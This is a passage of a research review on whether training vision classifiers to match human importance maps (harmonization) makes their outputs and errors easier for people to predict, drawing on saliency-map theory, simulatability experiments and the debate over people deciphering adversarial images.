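# Whether human-aligned feature importance makes vision models predictable to people

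## What it means to predict a vision model, and what human-aligned feature importance is

A computer vision model has human-aligned feature importance when the parts of an image that most affect its output are the parts people rely on to recognise what the image shows. Researchers can train a model towards this property or choose one that already has it. A person who works with a vision model needs some idea of what it will output, and especially of when the output will be wrong. People often suppose that human-aligned feature importance makes a model easier to predict, which is one reason to want it.

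Most of the models discussed here are image classifiers, programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Many are neural networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories such as "hare" and "shovel". During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to lower a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the true labels. Nobody writes a rule for telling a hare from a leopard, so there is none to consult when the network mislabels a picture.

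### Saliency maps and human importance maps

A saliency map is a picture that estimates how much each region of an image counted towards a model's output. It is produced by an attribution method. The simplest method computes a gradient for each pixel, which measures how much the score for a label would change if that pixel changed slightly. Other methods cover patches of the image and record how far the score falls. Different methods can give different maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, describes clusters of methods that tend to give similar maps and recommends combining methods from different clusters.

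A human importance map shows which regions of an image people need, or choose, to recognise the object in it. The main example is ClickMe, an online game that *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) used to collect such maps. A player saw an ImageNet photograph with its category above it and painted over the parts most useful for recognising that category. The brush uncovered small squares of the image for a neural network, which had to classify the photograph from those squares alone. The round ended when the network succeeded or after seven seconds, and faster success earned more points. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps on 196,499 images, so an average image has maps from only two or three people. Players mostly painted faces on animals, even snakes, and favoured the front of vehicles, with its engines, cockpits and wheels.

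Linsley and colleagues found that ClickMe maps correlate strongly with maps from an earlier version of the game in which both partners were people. This is evidence against the possibility that players learned what suits the network instead of what suits the human eye. They also flashed partly masked photographs at 120 online participants, who had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each one showed an animal. Participants reached their best accuracy once 40% of the ClickMe regions, or 6% of all pixels, were visible. A separate group, whose images were masked according to what draws the eye in free viewing, needed the full image. The ClickMe regions are therefore enough for a quick animal-or-not decision, but the experiment did not test the finer task of telling 1,000 categories apart.

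### How harmonization works

A harmonized model is one whose training includes a penalty for saliency maps that differ from human importance maps. The method comes from Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. Ordinary training lowers the classification loss, usually with a small term that keeps the weights from growing large. Harmonization adds a term for the maps, so that the algorithm lowers the sum

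L = L_class + λ₁ Σᵢ ‖ [z(Pᵢ(s))]⁺ − [z(Pᵢ(h))]⁺ ‖² + λ₂ ‖θ‖²

Here s is the model's saliency map for an image, h is the ClickMe map for the same image, and θ stands for the model's weights. Pᵢ blurs and shrinks a map to the i-th of several sizes, because brushstrokes are not accurate to the pixel. z rescales each map to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that maps in different units can be compared. The plus sign keeps only above-average values, which limits the penalty to the most important regions. λ₁ sets how heavily the loss weights a mismatch between maps relative to a wrong label. Fel and colleagues used only the classification loss for images without a ClickMe map.

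Fel and colleagues harmonized four networks: VGG16 (2014), ResNet50 (2015), EfficientNetB0 (2019) and the Vision Transformer, or ViT (2020). They measured strategy alignment, or how well a model's saliency maps match human importance maps for the same images, by dividing the average rank correlation between the two by the correlation between maps from random halves of the human players (0.66). A score of 100% means a model's maps resemble human maps as closely as the two halves' maps resemble each other. The ViT's alignment rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (a raw correlation of roughly 0.19 to 0.48), and its accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 showed similar improvements. EfficientNetB0 became much more aligned, but its accuracy barely improved. All four networks are now old, and Fel and colleagues left open how much the method would help a larger model such as CLIP (2021), citing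 the cost of training one.

Linsley and colleagues had already tried a version of the penalty in 2018. They added an attention module to a ResNet-50, which amplifies some image regions and damps others, and penalised differences between the module's activity and the ClickMe maps. The error rate on their test set fell from 53.90% to 49.29%. Performance did not improve when they applied the maps directly to the features of an ordinary ResNet-50, so the benefit depends on where in the network the penalty acts.

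How one measures the result also matters, because the claim that a harmonized model "uses the regions people use" is about its gradients. In an appendix, Fel and colleagues traced the ViT's attention weights, which govern how much each image patch contributes to later layers, and compared the traces with ClickMe maps. The correlation was 0.393 for the ordinary ViT and 0.38 for the harmonized one. The penalty changed the gradients, which it targets, but left attention about the same. Fel and colleagues infer that harmonization changes how the network integrates visual information and not how it allocates attention.

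### The claim that alignment makes a model predictable

Fel and colleagues write in their introduction that more human-like models of object recognition would "resolve the problems with" the predictability and interpretability of deep networks. Fel's thesis presents the idea more cautiously, as a hypothesis that saliency maps often fail to help people because the model's strategies are too far from human reasoning, and that aligning the model could make its workings more transparent. Fel suggests that among equally accurate models, some may have strategies that are closer to human ones or easier to "meta-predict", meaning easier for a person to guess. The thesis then shows that harmonization raises alignment and accuracy, but its chapter on alignment has no experiment in which people guess a harmonized model's outputs.

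Spelled out, the claim runs through four steps:

1. The model uses the image regions that people use.
2. So it treats what is in those regions as people do.
3. So it errs as people do.
4. So people can foresee its errors.

Harmonization acts directly on the choice of regions. Each "so" after that needs evidence of its own.

A model and a person may rely on the same regions of an image but use different information from them. As Fel points out, knowing that a dog's ear counted towards the label does not tell anyone whether the model responds to a pointed ear or a round one, or to a narrow or a broad base. Fel and colleagues also warn that there is "no guarantee" that two observers who agree on the important regions use them alike. To test this, they uncovered growing portions of the important regions and recorded how fast accuracy rose on the animal-or-not decision. The harmonized ViT followed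 the human curve more closely than the ordinary ViT did, although nothing in the penalty required it. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one coarse decision.

More recently, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, compared six vision transformers and found no significant correlation between strategy alignment and how well people could point to where a model's internal features respond. They conclude that a model can rely on the same image regions as people and still encode them in features that people cannot make sense of. The comparison could have missed a link, because it covered only six models and none of them was harmonized.

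A theorem in Fel's thesis shows that if two models have identical saliency maps on every possible input, their outputs are identical up to a constant. The theorem covers several attribution methods. It holds for gradients because two functions with the same slope everywhere can differ only by a constant. Harmonization is far from meeting this condition, since it compares blurred and rescaled maps, with the low values removed, on a limited set of photographs. The human map is also a record of brushstrokes, not the gradient of anything a person computes. Even the constant can matter, because a model that chooses between two labels by whether a score is above zero may change its answer when the score shifts.

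A model that treats image regions as people do could still err on different images than they do. A person and a model may both go by the shape of an ear but draw the line between two breeds in different places, so they misclassify different dogs. Researchers can measure this with error consistency, the agreement between two observers on which images they get right or wrong, corrected for the agreement expected by chance given their accuracies.

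The last step, from shared errors to foresight, works for predicting a model's outputs but not for recognizing its failures. Suppose a photograph of a husky looks like a wolf to both the model and a person. The person expects the model to give the answer they would give themselves (belief projection), so they correctly predict the output "wolf". But they also believe that answer is true, so they give no warning. An observer who shared every one of a model's mistakes could predict all its outputs and never notice a failure. To flag one, they would need something more, such as a sense that the picture is a hard one.

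### Showing a map and changing the model

Discussions of whether human-aligned feature importance makes vision models predictable often merge two questions. One is whether showing people a saliency map helps them predict a given model, which an experimenter can test by keeping the model fixed and varying what people see. The other is whether an aligned model is easier to predict, with or without a map, which requires varying the model and keeping what people see fixed. Fel similarly argues that when saliency maps fail to help, the fault may lie with the model or with the explanation, and that the remedies differ.

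Results on whether maps help people predict a model cannot stand in for results on whether alignment makes the model predictable. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) trained people to guess a classifier's outputs and computed a utility score, now a common measure. The score is prediction match after training with explanations, divided by prediction match after training without them. Prediction match is the share of trials on which a person's guess equals the model's actual output, whether or not that output is correct. If people matched one model on 60% of trials without maps and 66% with them, and another model on 85% either way, the utility scores would be 1.1 and 1.0. Maps would help only with the first model, which is much harder to predict. An aligned model might even make its maps redundant, because they would point to regions the observer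 already had in mind.

### Forward simulation, and why overall match misleads

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) calls a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. The paper follows a 2017 proposal by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, in which the person also sees an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which concerns language models, gives the same two definitions.

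People can correctly guess a model's output without understanding the model. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) describes two cases in which a correct guess is no evidence of an explanation's quality, when the explanation gives away the output and when the output is easy to guess from the input alone. Experimenters can deal with leaks by withholding explanations during the test, as *ConSim* (2025) does. Easy guesses are the bigger problem in vision, because most photographs have an obvious right answer and a good classifier usually gives it.

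If a model is right on 90 of 100 images, an observer who always names the true object matches it 90 times and foresees none of its 10 errors. For a model with accuracy a,

overall match = a × (match on correct trials) + (1 − a) × (match on error trials)

where an error trial is one on which the model's output is wrong. The more accurate the model, the less its error trials count towards the total, though these are the trials people most need to foresee. Harmonization makes the problem worse, because it can raise accuracy as well as alignment. If a harmonized model gets 4 more images in 100 right, the observer who always names the true object gains 4 points of prediction match and has learned nothing about the model.

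Three imaginary observers of the 90%-accurate model show how far the measures can come apart:

| Observer | Matches on 90 correct trials | Matches on 10 error trials | Overall match | Errors the observer expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the true object | 90 | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Expects errors on odd-looking images | 80 | 5 | 85% | 5 |
| Shares some of the model's mistakes | 88 | 4 | 92% | 0 |

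The observer with the lowest overall match is the only one who could have warned anybody.

*Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested whether online workers could predict if a 2016 model that answers questions about images would answer correctly. Workers with no experience of the model were right 62.66% of the time, about four points better than the 58.29% they would have scored by always saying "correct". In a separate task, workers had to guess the model's exact answer out of 1,000 possible ones. Inexperienced workers were right 21.27% of the time, while naming the model's most frequent answer to each question would have scored 31.43%. Predicting that a model will fail and predicting what it will say are different skills when there are many labels, but with only two, anyone who expects an error knows what the wrong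 answer must be.

One remedy is to balance the test between items the model gets right and items it gets wrong, as Hase and Bansal did, so that participants cannot succeed by guessing the true label. In one of their experiments, Colin and colleagues used ImageNet pictures, half of which the model had misclassified, and scored guesses against the model's output rather than the true label. On a balanced test with two labels, always naming the true object earns 50%, which is chance. But a good classifier in use fails far less often than this, and participants who see the model fail on half the images may come to expect failures. Experimenters can instead keep the natural error rate and report error trials separately, but if the model is right 90% of the time, they need about a thousand images to get a hundred error trials.

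## A theory of how people read a saliency map

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) proposes and tests a mathematical theory of how people infer a model's answer from a saliency map shown beside a photograph. In the theory, people start from belief projection, expecting the model to answer as they would. They then compare the map with the ones they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and lean towards the answer whose map matches best. The theory applies to saliency maps in general, and it implies that maps resembling human ones could make people more confident that a model is right when it is wrong.

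### Belief projection

Yang and colleagues take the idea of belief projection from research on how people predict one another. When people know nothing about another person's preferences or beliefs, they tend to assume these resemble their own, and they may assume the same of AI systems.

An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers supports this. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) showed participants ImageNet photographs with two labels each and asked which label ResNet-50 had chosen. One label was correct and the other was a foil, which was the network's actual answer on trials where it had erred. Participants got no feedback, and the network was wrong on two thirds of the photographs.

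A participant who recognised every object and assumed the network did too would have chosen the true label every time, and would have matched the network's predictions 33% of the time overall. The 76 participants who saw only the photographs and labels strongly tended to do this. They matched the network's answer 85% of the time when it was right but only 33% of the time when it was wrong, where coin flips would have matched half.

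Another 66 participants also saw saliency maps and example photographs of both categories. Their predictions matched the network's answer on 44% of its errors and 79% of its correct answers. In one trial, the photograph showed a barn, the network answered "flagpole", and the map gave more weight to a weathervane than to the building. A viewer who knows what a barn looks like could take that as a hint that the network was wrong. Across all 631 participants, who saw different combinations of maps, examples and labels, maps made predictions match the network more often on its errors and less often on its correct answers. Well-chosen examples helped when the network was right but made little difference when it was wrong.

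Seven separate raters judged whether they could tell each pair of categories apart. The more familiar the pair, the better participants matched the network's correct answers and the worse they matched its errors. Belief projection implies this pattern, because people who are sure of their own answer should also be sure of the network's. Seeing saliency maps weakened both effects.

Alternatively, participants may have assumed that the network was accurate, especially on easy pictures, without consulting their own answer. Yang and colleagues used the true label as a stand-in for what participants believed in their 2021 and 2022 experiments, so neither fully separates the two explanations. Photographs that people misidentify would separate them, because participants who project their own answer onto the network would expect it to make the same mistake.

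### From a map to a guess

The 2022 theory describes the effect of a map with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ_c′ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

Here x is the photograph, c is a label and e is the saliency map shown. P(c | x) is the prior, a person's belief, before seeing the map, that the network's answer is c. The prior favours the label the person would choose, which is how the theory includes belief projection. P(c | e, x) is the belief after seeing the map. The denominator sums over all the available labels, with c′ standing for each in turn, so that the beliefs add up to one.

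The remaining term, p(e | c, x), is the likelihood. It measures how readily the person would have produced the displayed map as a justification for label c:

p(e | c, x) = λ exp[−λ (1 − sim(e, eᴾ))]

In this formula, eᴾ is the projected map, which the person would draw for label c on this photograph. The similarity, sim, ranges from 0 for maps with no overlap to 1 for maps with the same pattern. λ is a positive number that sets how fast the likelihood falls as the displayed map becomes less similar to the projected map. With λ = 5, each loss of 0.1 in similarity multiplies the likelihood by about 0.61. Yang and colleagues chose an exponential because the psychologist Roger Shepard showed in 1987 that the tendency to generalise from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

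For the similarity itself they used the cosine measure,

sim(e, eᴾ) = Σᵢ eᵢ eᵢᴾ / (√Σᵢ eᵢ² √Σᵢ (eᵢᴾ)²)

where i counts the pixels, and eᵢ and eᵢᴾ are the values of the two maps at pixel i. The numerator is large when both maps are bright in the same places. The denominator corrects for how much of the image each map covers.

With only two labels, the formulas reduce to a single line:

ln(odds after the map) = ln(odds before the map) + λ (s_true − s_foil)

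The odds are the belief in the true label divided by the belief in the foil, and s_true and s_foil are the displayed map's similarities to the drawings for the two labels. Only the difference between the similarities matters, so a map leaves the odds unchanged if it fits both drawings equally well or fits neither. The second case is surprising, because a map that highlights an empty corner of the sky might be expected to make people suspicious. In 2021 Yang and colleagues suggested that maps expose errors partly by showing attention to parts of the image that represent neither category, an effect the two-label formula cannot capture.

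### The preregistered test

Yang and colleagues again used ResNet-50. They chose 30 ImageNet categories and took three photographs for each: one that the network classified correctly, one that it misclassified, and another misclassified one from a collection of natural images that are unusually hard for classifiers. They left out one photograph, so the test had 30 correct trials and 59 error trials. Each trial offered the true label and a foil. On error trials the foil was the network's answer, and on correct trials it was the category the network most easily confuses with the true one.

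Four groups of people took part:

- 41 people guessed the network's answer without a map. Their answers supplied the prior, so if 80% of them chose the true label for a photograph, the prior for that label was 0.8.
- 46 people guessed with the map on display.
- 65 people drew around the object that the true label names.
- 72 people drew around the regions they believed "the robot" had attended to in arriving at the foil.

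The researchers used the average drawing for each label as the projected map. To make the saliency maps, they hid parts of each photograph behind 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that resulted in higher network confidence in the target label.

They preregistered the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. They departed from the plan once, relaxing the rule for discarding careless drawings because it would have removed 82% of one drawing group and 65% of the other. The results were much the same under either rule.

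Without a map, people chose the true label on 73% of trials, although it was the network's answer on only 34%. The coefficients of the researchers' regression give the average prediction match in each condition:

| | Without a map | With a map |
|---|---|---|
| Network correct (30 photographs) | 86% | 83% |
| Network wrong (59 photographs) | 33% | 47% |

Maps helped on error trials, but even then people did slightly worse than coin flips. Similarly, in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw maps matched only 47% of one kind of error and 37% of another. The effect of maps also varied considerably between images. In the 2022 test, maps lowered prediction match on 33 of the 89 photographs.

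The maps' effect on overall match looks better because the share of errors is high. If the averages in the table held for a network wrong on only 10% of images, maps would lower overall match slightly, from about 81% to 79%. They would raise it only for networks wrong on more than about 18% of images. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of photographs.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory by fitting λ, its only free parameter, to 88 of the 89 photographs and predicting people's answers on the one left out, repeating this for every photograph. The theory's average squared error was 0.014 lower than that of the prior alone (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). The theory also did better than two altered versions, one that replaced the cosine measure with the sum of pixel-by-pixel differences and one whose likelihood did not fall steadily as the maps became less alike.

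Across the photographs, the theory's estimates of prediction match had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual prediction match. Yang and colleagues had not preregistered this figure, and some of the correlation must come from the prior, because the group without maps had already shown which of the network's answers were hard to guess. Comparing the theory with the prior alone better isolates what the map adds. Maps changed prediction match by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17, which implies an average squared error of about 0.035 for the prior alone. By that estimate, including the map removes about two fifths of the error.

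### A worked error trial

Suppose the photograph shows a barn and the network's answer is "flagpole". Before seeing a map, a person gives the true label a probability of 0.8 and the foil 0.2. Let λ be 5, which is only illustrative because Yang and colleagues do not report the value they fitted.

First, let the map highlight a pole-like part of the scene, so that its similarity is 0.3 to the person's drawing for "barn" and 0.7 to the drawing for "flagpole". The likelihoods are

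- barn: 5 × exp(−5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.15
- flagpole: 5 × exp(−5 × 0.3) ≈ 1.12

Multiplying each by its prior gives about 0.12 and 0.22. The belief in "barn" is then 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.22), or about 0.35. The person now correctly expects the network to answer "flagpole".

Now suppose the network gives the same wrong answer but its map looks human, with a similarity of 0.7 to the drawing for "barn" and 0.5 to the drawing for "flagpole". The likelihoods become 1.12 and 0.41, and the person's belief in "barn" rises to about 0.92, so the map has moved the person further from the network's actual answer.

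The choice of λ changes the size of these shifts but not their direction:

| λ | Belief in the true label after the first map | After the human-looking map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.97 |

If a model's maps look human whether the model is right or wrong, people may miss its errors. This is an inference from the theory. Yang and colleagues did not test an aligned model or compare human-looking maps with odd ones on the same errors.

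The same map would help on correct trials, because there the network's answer is the true label. If a network is right on 90% of images, and every trial has the prior and the human-looking map of the example, the maps would raise overall prediction match from 74% to 83% but lower match on error trials from 20% to 8%. An experimenter who reported only the overall figure would conclude that the maps had made the network more predictable.

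Two other papers describe the same danger without the mathematics. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023) divides reading a map into three stages: perceiving the image and the map, judging how well the map fits the object, and predicting the model's answer. In one of its hypothetical cases, the map covers a beagle acceptably well, so the viewer expects the answer "beagle", but the model answers "grass". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) warns that a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not the model is correct.

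Under this theory, people who don't see a map rely only on their prior, which depends on the photograph and the labels and would be the same for any network they know nothing about. Alignment could then make a network easier to predict only by changing its answers so that more of them match what people already expect.

### Whether maps still look human when the model is wrong

The inference matters for harmonized models only if their maps still resemble human ones on error trials. The published scores do not show whether they do, because Fel and colleagues averaged alignment over ClickMe images from ImageNet's validation set without separating the images a model classified correctly from those it got wrong. The harmonized ViT's average of 72.6% could mean equal alignment on both groups. If the model were right on 80% of the images, it could also mean 90% alignment on those and 3% on the errors.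 Its maps would give little warning of a failure in the first case but might give a clear one in the second.

The training method gives some reason to expect the first. The harmonization penalty applies whether or not the network classifies an image correctly, so a strange map is penalized even when the network is wrong. But ClickMe players marked the features that matter for the true label, while a map on an error trial explains the incorrect label the network chose.

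Ordinary networks sometimes produce human-looking maps for wrong answers. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021) compared a ResNet-50's saliency maps with boxes around the objects in ImageNet photographs. They measured overlap as the area the map and the box share, divided by the total area they cover together. They call an image a "confuser" when the overlap is high but the answer is wrong, as when the network called a moped a "motor scooter" or a snowplow a "pickup". They call it a "distractor" when the overlap is low and the answer is wrong, as when the network answered "church" for a photograph of a moped with a church behind it.

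Under Yang and colleagues' theory, the distractor's map should help a viewer predict the model's label, because a person would draw around the church to justify "church" and around the moped to justify "moped". A confuser's map should have little effect, because a person would draw around the same vehicle for either label, so a viewer who expected the true label would still expect it. Some confusers are hardly failures, though. Boggust and colleagues trace the moped case to an ambiguous ImageNet label. Their examples show that human-looking maps occur on errors, but not how often.

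In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan extended the comparison to 195 ImageNet models and found that a model can have well-aligned maps but low accuracy. One reason they suggest is that a misleading cue, such as the redness of an apple, can lie inside the object. A low-accuracy model's average alignment could hardly be high if its maps were poorly aligned on every image it misclassified. This is indirect evidence that maps can be well aligned when the model is wrong, because the paper also reports averages over all images.

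Some evidence points the other way. *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System* (2021) compared a network's maps with records of where people looked as they read characters. The two agreed on characters the network classified correctly and differed on those it got wrong. If harmonized models behaved the same way, an odd map would still be a useful warning. However, at the time of the comparison, the network had not been trained to match the regions people look at.

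A saliency map can also look odd when the model's answer is correct. In *GLIMPSE* (2025), which studies models that answer questions about images, one model answered correctly while relying on the surface and lines of a sports court, whereas people had attended to the players. Viewers who treat every departure from human attention as a sign of error would wrongly distrust such answers. This may partly explain why maps slightly lowered prediction match on correct trials in both experiments by Yang and colleagues.

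A harmonized model's map might also look wrong to a viewer. ClickMe maps favour parts of objects, such as an animal's face, whereas the people who drew for the true label in the 2022 experiment enclosed the whole object. The cosine measure treats excess and shortfall alike. A uniform map that covers the object and an equal area around it scores 0.71, as does one that covers exactly half of the object. But Zhao and colleagues found that people more readily accept maps that extend beyond the object than maps that cover too little of it. A harmonized model's map of a dog's face might therefore reassure people less than its similarity score suggests.

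For a direct test, researchers could score a harmonized model's maps separately on correct and error trials, then show people maps from both and ask them to guess the model's answers.

### Other ways of reading an explanation

Yang and colleagues fitted their theory to the average response for each photograph. A formula can match an average even if few individuals reason the way it describes. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied individual reasoning, though with tables of numbers instead of images. Participants saw five attributes of a case, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine, and guessed which of two labels a model had given it. Some also saw an importance score for each attribute. Like a saliency map, these scores show how much something counted but not which answer it favoured. Others saw signed scores, which show both.

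Rawshan and colleagues first asked 20 students to think aloud as they guessed, and identified four strategies:

- Some ignored the scores, picked a few attributes that seemed to matter in general, and recalled earlier cases with similar values.
- Some let the scores choose the attributes for each case, then recalled earlier cases that were similar on those attributes.
- Some worked out which label each attribute favoured and added up the evidence.
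- A few looked for patterns in the scores alone and disregarded the attributes' values, which is a mistake because the same score can support either label.

The researchers then built a computer model of each strategy and fitted the models to the guesses of 335 online participants. Among people shown importance scores, adding up the evidence was the most common strategy, at 37% to 39% across three datasets. Between 22% and 35% appeared to ignore the scores. With signed scores, the adding strategy fitted everyone whose answers were better than random. The models assigned higher probability to people's guesses than three standard machine-learning methods did, but a small neural network did better for signed scores on a measure that penalises extra parameters.

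*CoAX* cites the theory of Yang and colleagues as a model of what people expect a saliency map to look like, but does not test it against the four strategies. The tasks also differ. Rawshan and colleagues chose topics that participants knew little about, so participants had less to project onto the model. Each session also included ten training trials with feedback. Several of the strategies depend on remembering those trials, but the theory has no term for learning from earlier cases.

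In the worked example, if people read saliency maps partly by recalling earlier ones, a viewer who had seen the network fail several times even though its map was squarely on the object might stop finding such maps reassuring. Someone new to the network would have no such failures to recall.

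## Experiments without explanations: guessing a model's answer from the image

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested how well people can guess a network's answer from the image alone, with no saliency map and no knowledge of the network. They used adversarial images, which are designed to make a network misclassify them. These seem like the worst case for unaided guessing because the network's answers usually strike people as absurd. Some are "fooling" images, meaningless patterns that a network labels with high confidence as a familiar object. Others are perturbed images, ordinary pictures with small changes that switch the network's label.

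Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers", and asked them to guess those answers. In the first experiment, 200 people recruited online saw 48 images that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to fool AlexNet (2012). Each image came with two labels: AlexNet's own and a foil picked at random from the labels of the other 47 images. Guesses matched AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

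A random foil makes the task easy. Someone might choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob just because bagels are golden. The second version therefore used AlexNet's second-ranked label as the foil, such as "pretzel" for the same blob, and prediction match fell to 62%. In a third version, participants chose from all 48 labels and matched AlexNet on 10% of the images, about five times the chance rate.

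Other experiments in the series used different images:

- eight patterns that look like television static, from which participants picked the one that best fitted a label such as "robin"
- 100 handwritten digits, altered so that LeNet (1998) misread them
- 22 photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, which Inception V3 (2015) misclassified
- 106 computer-rendered objects with a surface texture that made Inception V3 misclassify them from several angles

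Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants and how many images scored above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the published data to work out the average match for every version:

| Task | Chance | Average match | Participants above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random foil | 50% | 74% | 98% | 94% |
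| Fooling images, first against second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% | 71% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% | 79% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% | 81% |
| Static patterns, eight to choose from | 12.5% | 29% | 81% | 100% |
| Perturbed digits, nine to choose from | 11.1% | 16% | 89% | 73% |
| Photographs with an altered corner, random foil | 50% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
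| Rendered objects, random foil | 50% | 60% | 83% | 78% |

The digits are the hardest case for someone who expects the network to classify images as a person would, because an altered 4 still looks like a 4. The instructions ruled that answer out, so people had to guess which other digit the network had reported. They were right 16% of the time, only five percentage points above chance. They did much better on the photographs, but the altered patch in a photograph sometimes looks like a miniature of the object the network named.

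Participants in all these experiments already knew that the machine's answers were odd, so they only had to say which failure had occurred, not foresee one. They were also never offered the true label as an alternative to the network's answer. When Yang and colleagues offered it, people without maps chose ResNet-50's answer for only a third of its errors.

### Matching a network by giving one's own answer

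The "What is this?" version used the same 48 images and 48 labels, but a new group of participants picked the label they would give each image themselves instead of trying to think like a machine. They matched AlexNet on an average of 4.78 of the 48 images, compared with 4.86 for the group that tried to predict the machine's answers.

People therefore matched the machine's labels almost as well when they named the image for themselves as when they tried to predict the machine. The simplest explanation is belief projection. It also fits this result better than the rival idea that people merely assume a network is accurate, because a meaningless pattern has no correct label. The evidence is indirect, though, because different people took the two versions, and similar averages can hide different choices on particular images. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog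 post that reanalyses the same data, also finds it unclear how far guessing the machine's label differs from simply classifying the image.

A high score in such an experiment therefore measures how much a network's labels resemble human ones, and participants can score well without knowing anything about the network.

Zhou and Firestone suggest that people's labels overlap with the classifier's because the experiment restricted people in the same way as the classifier. A person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier can't express this difference and must give every image its best-fitting label. People in the experiment likewise had to choose a label for patterns they would normally not call anything.

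### How far the agreement extends

Dujmović and colleagues argue that the published percentages make the agreement look stronger than it is. In the 48-label versions, a participant who matched AlexNet on two images counted as agreeing with it, just like one who matched it on all 48. Half of those who matched it on exactly one image also counted. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would appear to agree with the network. None of the 335 real participants in the two versions matched AlexNet on half or more of the images.

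Agreement also varied widely between images. A few fooling images depict what the network named, such as a chain-link fence. Others share a colour or shape with the named object, but also with many other things. On at least three quarters of the images, the label people chose most often was not AlexNet's. On average, AlexNet's label ranked ninth or tenth among people's choices.

Dujmović and colleagues ran new experiments to test whether people were making educated guesses from such features. In the first, participants saw ten of the fooling images, each with the network's label and three foils. For one group, the foils were drawn at random from the original 48 labels. For the other, the researchers chose foils that shared a visible feature with the image. For a bright orange curve that the network called a volcano, these were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Participants chose the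 network's label 49.8% of the time with random foils but 28.5% of the time with the similar ones, where chance was 25%.

The choice of image mattered as much. The evolutionary algorithm had produced five images for each category, and 100 people picked the ones that looked most and least like the object. New participants then guessed the network's labels for these images, with randomly chosen labels as foils. They scored well above chance on the images that looked most like the object and below chance on those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both.

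The agreement disappeared with some images. Dujmović and colleagues made their own static patterns to fool AlexNet and ResNet-18 (2015), and asked people which of three patterns contained a given object. People did no better than chance overall, and their accuracy was not significantly above chance for any single pattern.

Firestone reviewed the paper for *eLife*, which published the signed review with the response from Dujmović and colleagues. Firestone argued that the 2019 experiments set out to refute a specific claim by the makers of the fooling images, who had called them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and that counting the people who scored above chance suits that purpose. If 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, however little each of them loses. Firestone also objected that the researchers relied on their own human vision to choose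 the look-alike foils, so they naturally picked labels that would tempt other people, and that agreement still stayed slightly above chance. But Firestone accepted that people could not guess the model's answers for the new static patterns, and attributed this to the limits of eyesight.

Dujmović and colleagues replied that the 2019 paper had claimed more than this, including "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine. They also doubted that eyesight is the main explanation, because the same algorithm can produce some images that people can match and others that they can't, and because some attacks change features people easily see, such as an object's colour or pose.

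Firestone is right that people can guess the model's answer more often than chance. The average match was above chance in all eight versions, and 85% of images and 81% of participants in the first experiment were still above chance when the blog post counted only statistically reliable cases. But the critics have the better case on how often people guess right, which is what matters to anyone who needs to predict a model's output. The look-alike foils do not show how well people would guess in ordinary use, and random foils don't either, because they leave out most of the plausible wrong guesses. AlexNet, by contrast, chose "volcano" with more than 99% confidence from 1,000 labels that included all three look-alikes.

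The 48-label versions, which use no hand-picked foils, suggest that people can often narrow down the network's answer but seldom name it. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance, but nine in ten guesses were wrong.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher the faintest perturbations, such as a famous one that makes a network call a panda a gibbon. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later reported that subtle changes influence people too. This is still far from showing that people can predict a network's answer to such changes.

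A test closer to ordinary use would show people unaltered pictures and have them predict when a model will fail as well as how. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023) studied this in *When will AI misclassify?*, using natural photographs that fool classifiers. Earlier experiments had already done so for a model that answers questions.

### Predicting when a model will fail

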